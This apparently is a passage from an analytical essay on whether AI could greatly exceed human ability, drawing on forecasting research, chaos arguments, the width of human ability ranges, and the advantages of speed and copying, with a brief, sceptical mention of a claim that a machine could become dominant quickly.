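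Practice improves both, but only with good feedback. Weather forecasters face the same kind of task every day and soon find out whether they were right, while intelligence analysts face a different problem each time and may never find out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein add that practice only helps in a field with reliable patterns. In their view, medicine has them, but long-term political forecasting has practically none, so no amount of practice will make anyone good at it.

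Klein found that people's mental simulations are usually limited to about three causes and six steps. In one of his examples, a professor used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict how Poland's economy would change after communism. His predictions were fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than he expected, probably because the government was less willing to close unproductive factories. Adding that one factor might have improved his model considerably.

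Sotala argues that a machine with a larger working memory could handle far more factors and correct its model whenever a prediction failed. It could also investigate several parts of a question at once. In Tetlock's project, forecasters working in teams had Brier scores 0.05 to 0.10 better than similarly trained individuals in the first year, and 0.02 to 0.08 better in the second. Team members still had to read much of the same material and write to one another, and the parts of a single machine might not need to do either.

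The evidence that larger simulations would help is weaker. Superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other volunteers predicted events 100 days ahead. Sotala takes this as a sign that modest improvements in simulation can bring large gains. But he also thinks superforecasters probably did not consider vastly more factors than other people. If so, they may have been better at choosing and weighing factors, and we can't infer from their success how much a machine would gain by considering thousands.

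Sotala's argument about learning is stronger. Chess students improve by guessing a grandmaster's next move in a published game and then checking it. A machine could similarly learn from millions of recorded conversations without taking part in any. Some subjects, such as physics, would probably still need new experiments. Sotala also points out that greater ability still helps people within the top 1%. In a study of gifted adolescents by Lubinski, Benbow and their colleagues, 32% of the top quarter of this 1% earned doctorates, compared with 20% of the bottom quarter. The difference in tenured posts at leading American universities was proportionally larger, at 3% against 0.4%. But these posts are limited in number, so a small advantage in ability over other candidates can decide who gets one.

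Sotala concludes that the limits of prediction place no meaningful upper bound on AI's capabilities. He also considers it plausible that a machine could become a dominant power within days or weeks, but mainly because he found nothing that rules it out, which is a weak reason to expect it. One of his more specific suggestions was to combine programs that check mathematical proofs with a neural network that selects which steps to try. AlphaGeometry later used a similar combination successfully.

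### Are people already close to the limit?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human limitations matter enough for AI to far outperform people in only a few real tasks. Chess is an exception, because the rules are known exactly and looking further ahead nearly always helps. In other tasks, the best people may already get most of what is possible from the available information.

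One reply is that human limits come largely from biology. Sotala argues that it would be a strange coincidence if further intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the level human biology allows. This is a good reason to doubt that people are at the limit in every task, but not to expect a machine to do much better in any particular one, because the limit may come from the task. For instance, the accuracy of forecasts depends partly on how random the events are.

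Another reply is that better tools can make a field more predictable. Weather forecasting was once mostly guesswork, but it became much more reliable after meteorologists developed better theories. Sotala suggests that individual behaviour could also become more predictable, since simple programs can already infer personality from people's Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends can. But because the programs' lead is small, it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view about as well as Sotala's.

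The donation result is the strongest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor among the measured margins, because few people would have expected canvassing to be a task, like chess, where machines could far outperform people. Speeding up training code is also a real task with economic value, but the machine's result was compared with a few hours of human work, so the true margin is unknown. The forecasting results don't settle the matter, because nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' remaining error was avoidable.

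All these tasks are also unusually easy to score. Researchers can count won games and measure seconds or pounds, and developers can use the same measurements to train their models. Tasks such as running a school or negotiating a peace treaty provide much less feedback, and any claim about how few tasks allow large leads depends partly on how many tasks are like these. A few impressive results can show that exceptions exist outside games, but not how common they are.

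### Does skill matter in a chaotic world?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that extra skill yields little in a chaotic world. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala quotes, similarly argues that uncertainty dominates predictions beyond a certain time and "further computational power doesn't help".

If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 100 times its initial size, the forecast lasts 6.6 doublings, or about 13 days. If a machine made the initial measurements a thousand times more accurate, the error would need about ten more doublings, or 20 more days, to reach the same size. The forecast would then last about 33 days, only about two and a half times as long. Another thousandfold improvement would again add about 20 days.

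This argument is strong against a machine that plans everything years in advance, but weaker against one that keeps revising its plans. Sotala compares a capable machine with an expert game player, who can't work out a winning strategy before the first move but responds better than a novice as the game develops. Tetlock similarly argues that superforecasters might not have foreseen the attacks of 11 September 2001 but could have made good predictions about how America and the Taliban would respond.

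Small advantages can also add up. Suppose a machine has a 51% chance of winning each of a series of independent bets of equal size. After 100 bets, its chance of having won more than half is only about 54%. After 10,000, it is about 98%. Poker works roughly this way, which is why Kahneman and Klein describe it as a game that is highly uncertain but still rewards skill.

Fundraising is similar. Nobody can reliably predict whether one person will donate, but a better approach raises more money over thousands of conversations. In a war or an election, however, there may be only one chance to win, and the other side can change its methods after seeing what the machine does. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore most convincing for rare, large events that depend on decisions made long before.

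Chess and programming are weak evidence for or against this argument. A chess position is complicated, but both players can see all of it, and a program can simulate any sequence of moves exactly. In programming, it is easy to measure whether code runs faster. A machine could have a huge lead in these tasks and only a small lead in predicting next year's exchange rates.

### How wide is the human range?

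Differences in human ability are often small in absolute terms, even though they seem enormous. In 1935 the American psychologist David Wechsler, who later devised a widely used adult intelligence test, compared the best and worst performers out of every 1,000 people on a range of abilities, including physical ones such as running. He used measures with a true zero, so that one result could be twice another. The best performer was often only two to three times as good as the worst.

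Ratio comparisons require a scale with a true zero, which IQ lacks because its mean of 100 is only a convention. In an online debate about Wechsler's ratios, one participant calculated that a person 4 SD above the mean is 60% more intelligent than average, because an IQ of 160 is 60% higher than 100. If psychologists had chosen a mean of 1,000 and kept the SD at 15, the same person would have an IQ of 1,060 and seem only 6% more intelligent.

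Wechsler's ratios show that SDs can be misleading when comparing machines with people. Suppose the best of 1,000 people, at 3 SD above the mean, is 2.5 times as good as the worst, at 3 SD below it. The SD is then one-seventh of the mean. If scores stay normally distributed at the extremes, the best of 8 billion people would be only 1.9 times as good as the average person. A machine twice as good as the best person would be about 20 SD above the human mean. Two people as good as the best might together produce as much as this machine, even though 20 SD sounds like an enormous gap.

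Some human accomplishments vary by far more than Wechsler's ratios. Most people have never published a scientific paper, for example, while a few have published hundreds. One participant in the debate suggested that such accomplishments depend on the product of several abilities, like reasoning, having ideas and working hard. If there were five of these, and the best person at each were 2.5 times as good as the worst, the most productive person could be about 98 times as productive as the least.

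That would require one person to be best at all five and another worst at all five. If the five were unrelated and their logarithms were normally distributed, the best of 1,000 people would be only about eight times as productive as the worst. With correlations of 0.41 between the logarithms, the ratio would be about 28. Multiplication can therefore turn narrow ranges into wide ones, but not as wide as the first calculation suggests.

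Training also widens the range of human performance. Most people can repeat only four or five digits backwards, but memory champions train themselves to recall hundreds. In chess, Carlsen is rated 1,404 points above a modest tournament player with a rating of 1400, who could expect to score one point in about 3,200 games against him. That gap is much larger than the estimated 846 points between Carlsen and Stockfish.

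Some people take a narrow range of human performance as a sign that machines will pass through it quickly. If the best of 1,000 people performs 2.5 times as well as the worst, a machine whose performance doubled every year would go from the worst person's level to the best's in about 16 months. A much wider range would take longer to cross. But we can't infer from the width of the range how far beyond it a machine could go. People have broadly similar brains and bodies, which could make their results similar whether the ultimate limit was just above the human record or a million times higher.

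### Combination, records and copies

A machine could outperform people by combining human-level abilities, by exceeding human records, or by working faster or in many copies. These advantages differ greatly in size.

A machine that matched the best human score on each of ten abilities would have a total 9.2 SD above the mean, compared with 6.3 SD for the best all-round person. If each ability's SD is one-seventh of its mean, as with Wechsler-like abilities, the machine's total would be only about 18% higher than that person's. The advantage is larger when abilities multiply rather than add. In the example with five correlated abilities, a machine that matched the world record on each would be nearly four times as productive as the best person. Both figures assume that the machine can use its abilities together as well as a person can.

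No general limit applies to how far a machine could exceed the best human performance. Computers can store trillions of digits, while the best human memorisers recall hundreds or thousands in a competition. In other tasks, such as forecasting, the limit may be close to the best human score. A machine's lead therefore has to be measured separately for each task, since a thousandfold lead in memory is no reason to expect even a twofold lead in judgement.

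Speed and copying can also help a machine exceed human records. Since 2013, Stockfish's developers have tested their changes in more than 10 billion games, using over 20,900 years of processor time. A person who played ten games a day for 60 years would play about 219,000 games. AlphaZero needed only nine hours of playing against itself on many processors to prepare for its match with Stockfish.

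Faster thinking helps less when a project involves waiting. Suppose a scientist spends eight weeks thinking and two weeks waiting for cells to grow. A machine that thought 50 times as fast would finish the project in just over two weeks, which is less than five times as fast as the scientist. The machine could run many projects at once, but only if it had enough laboratories.

Copies are most useful for work that people can divide into independent pieces. An AI system no better than a professional canvasser could hold 10,000 conversations at once and raise up to 10,000 times as much money in the same time. Being three times as effective in each conversation is a small advantage by comparison. The total would level off as the copies ran out of willing donors or competed for the same people's money.
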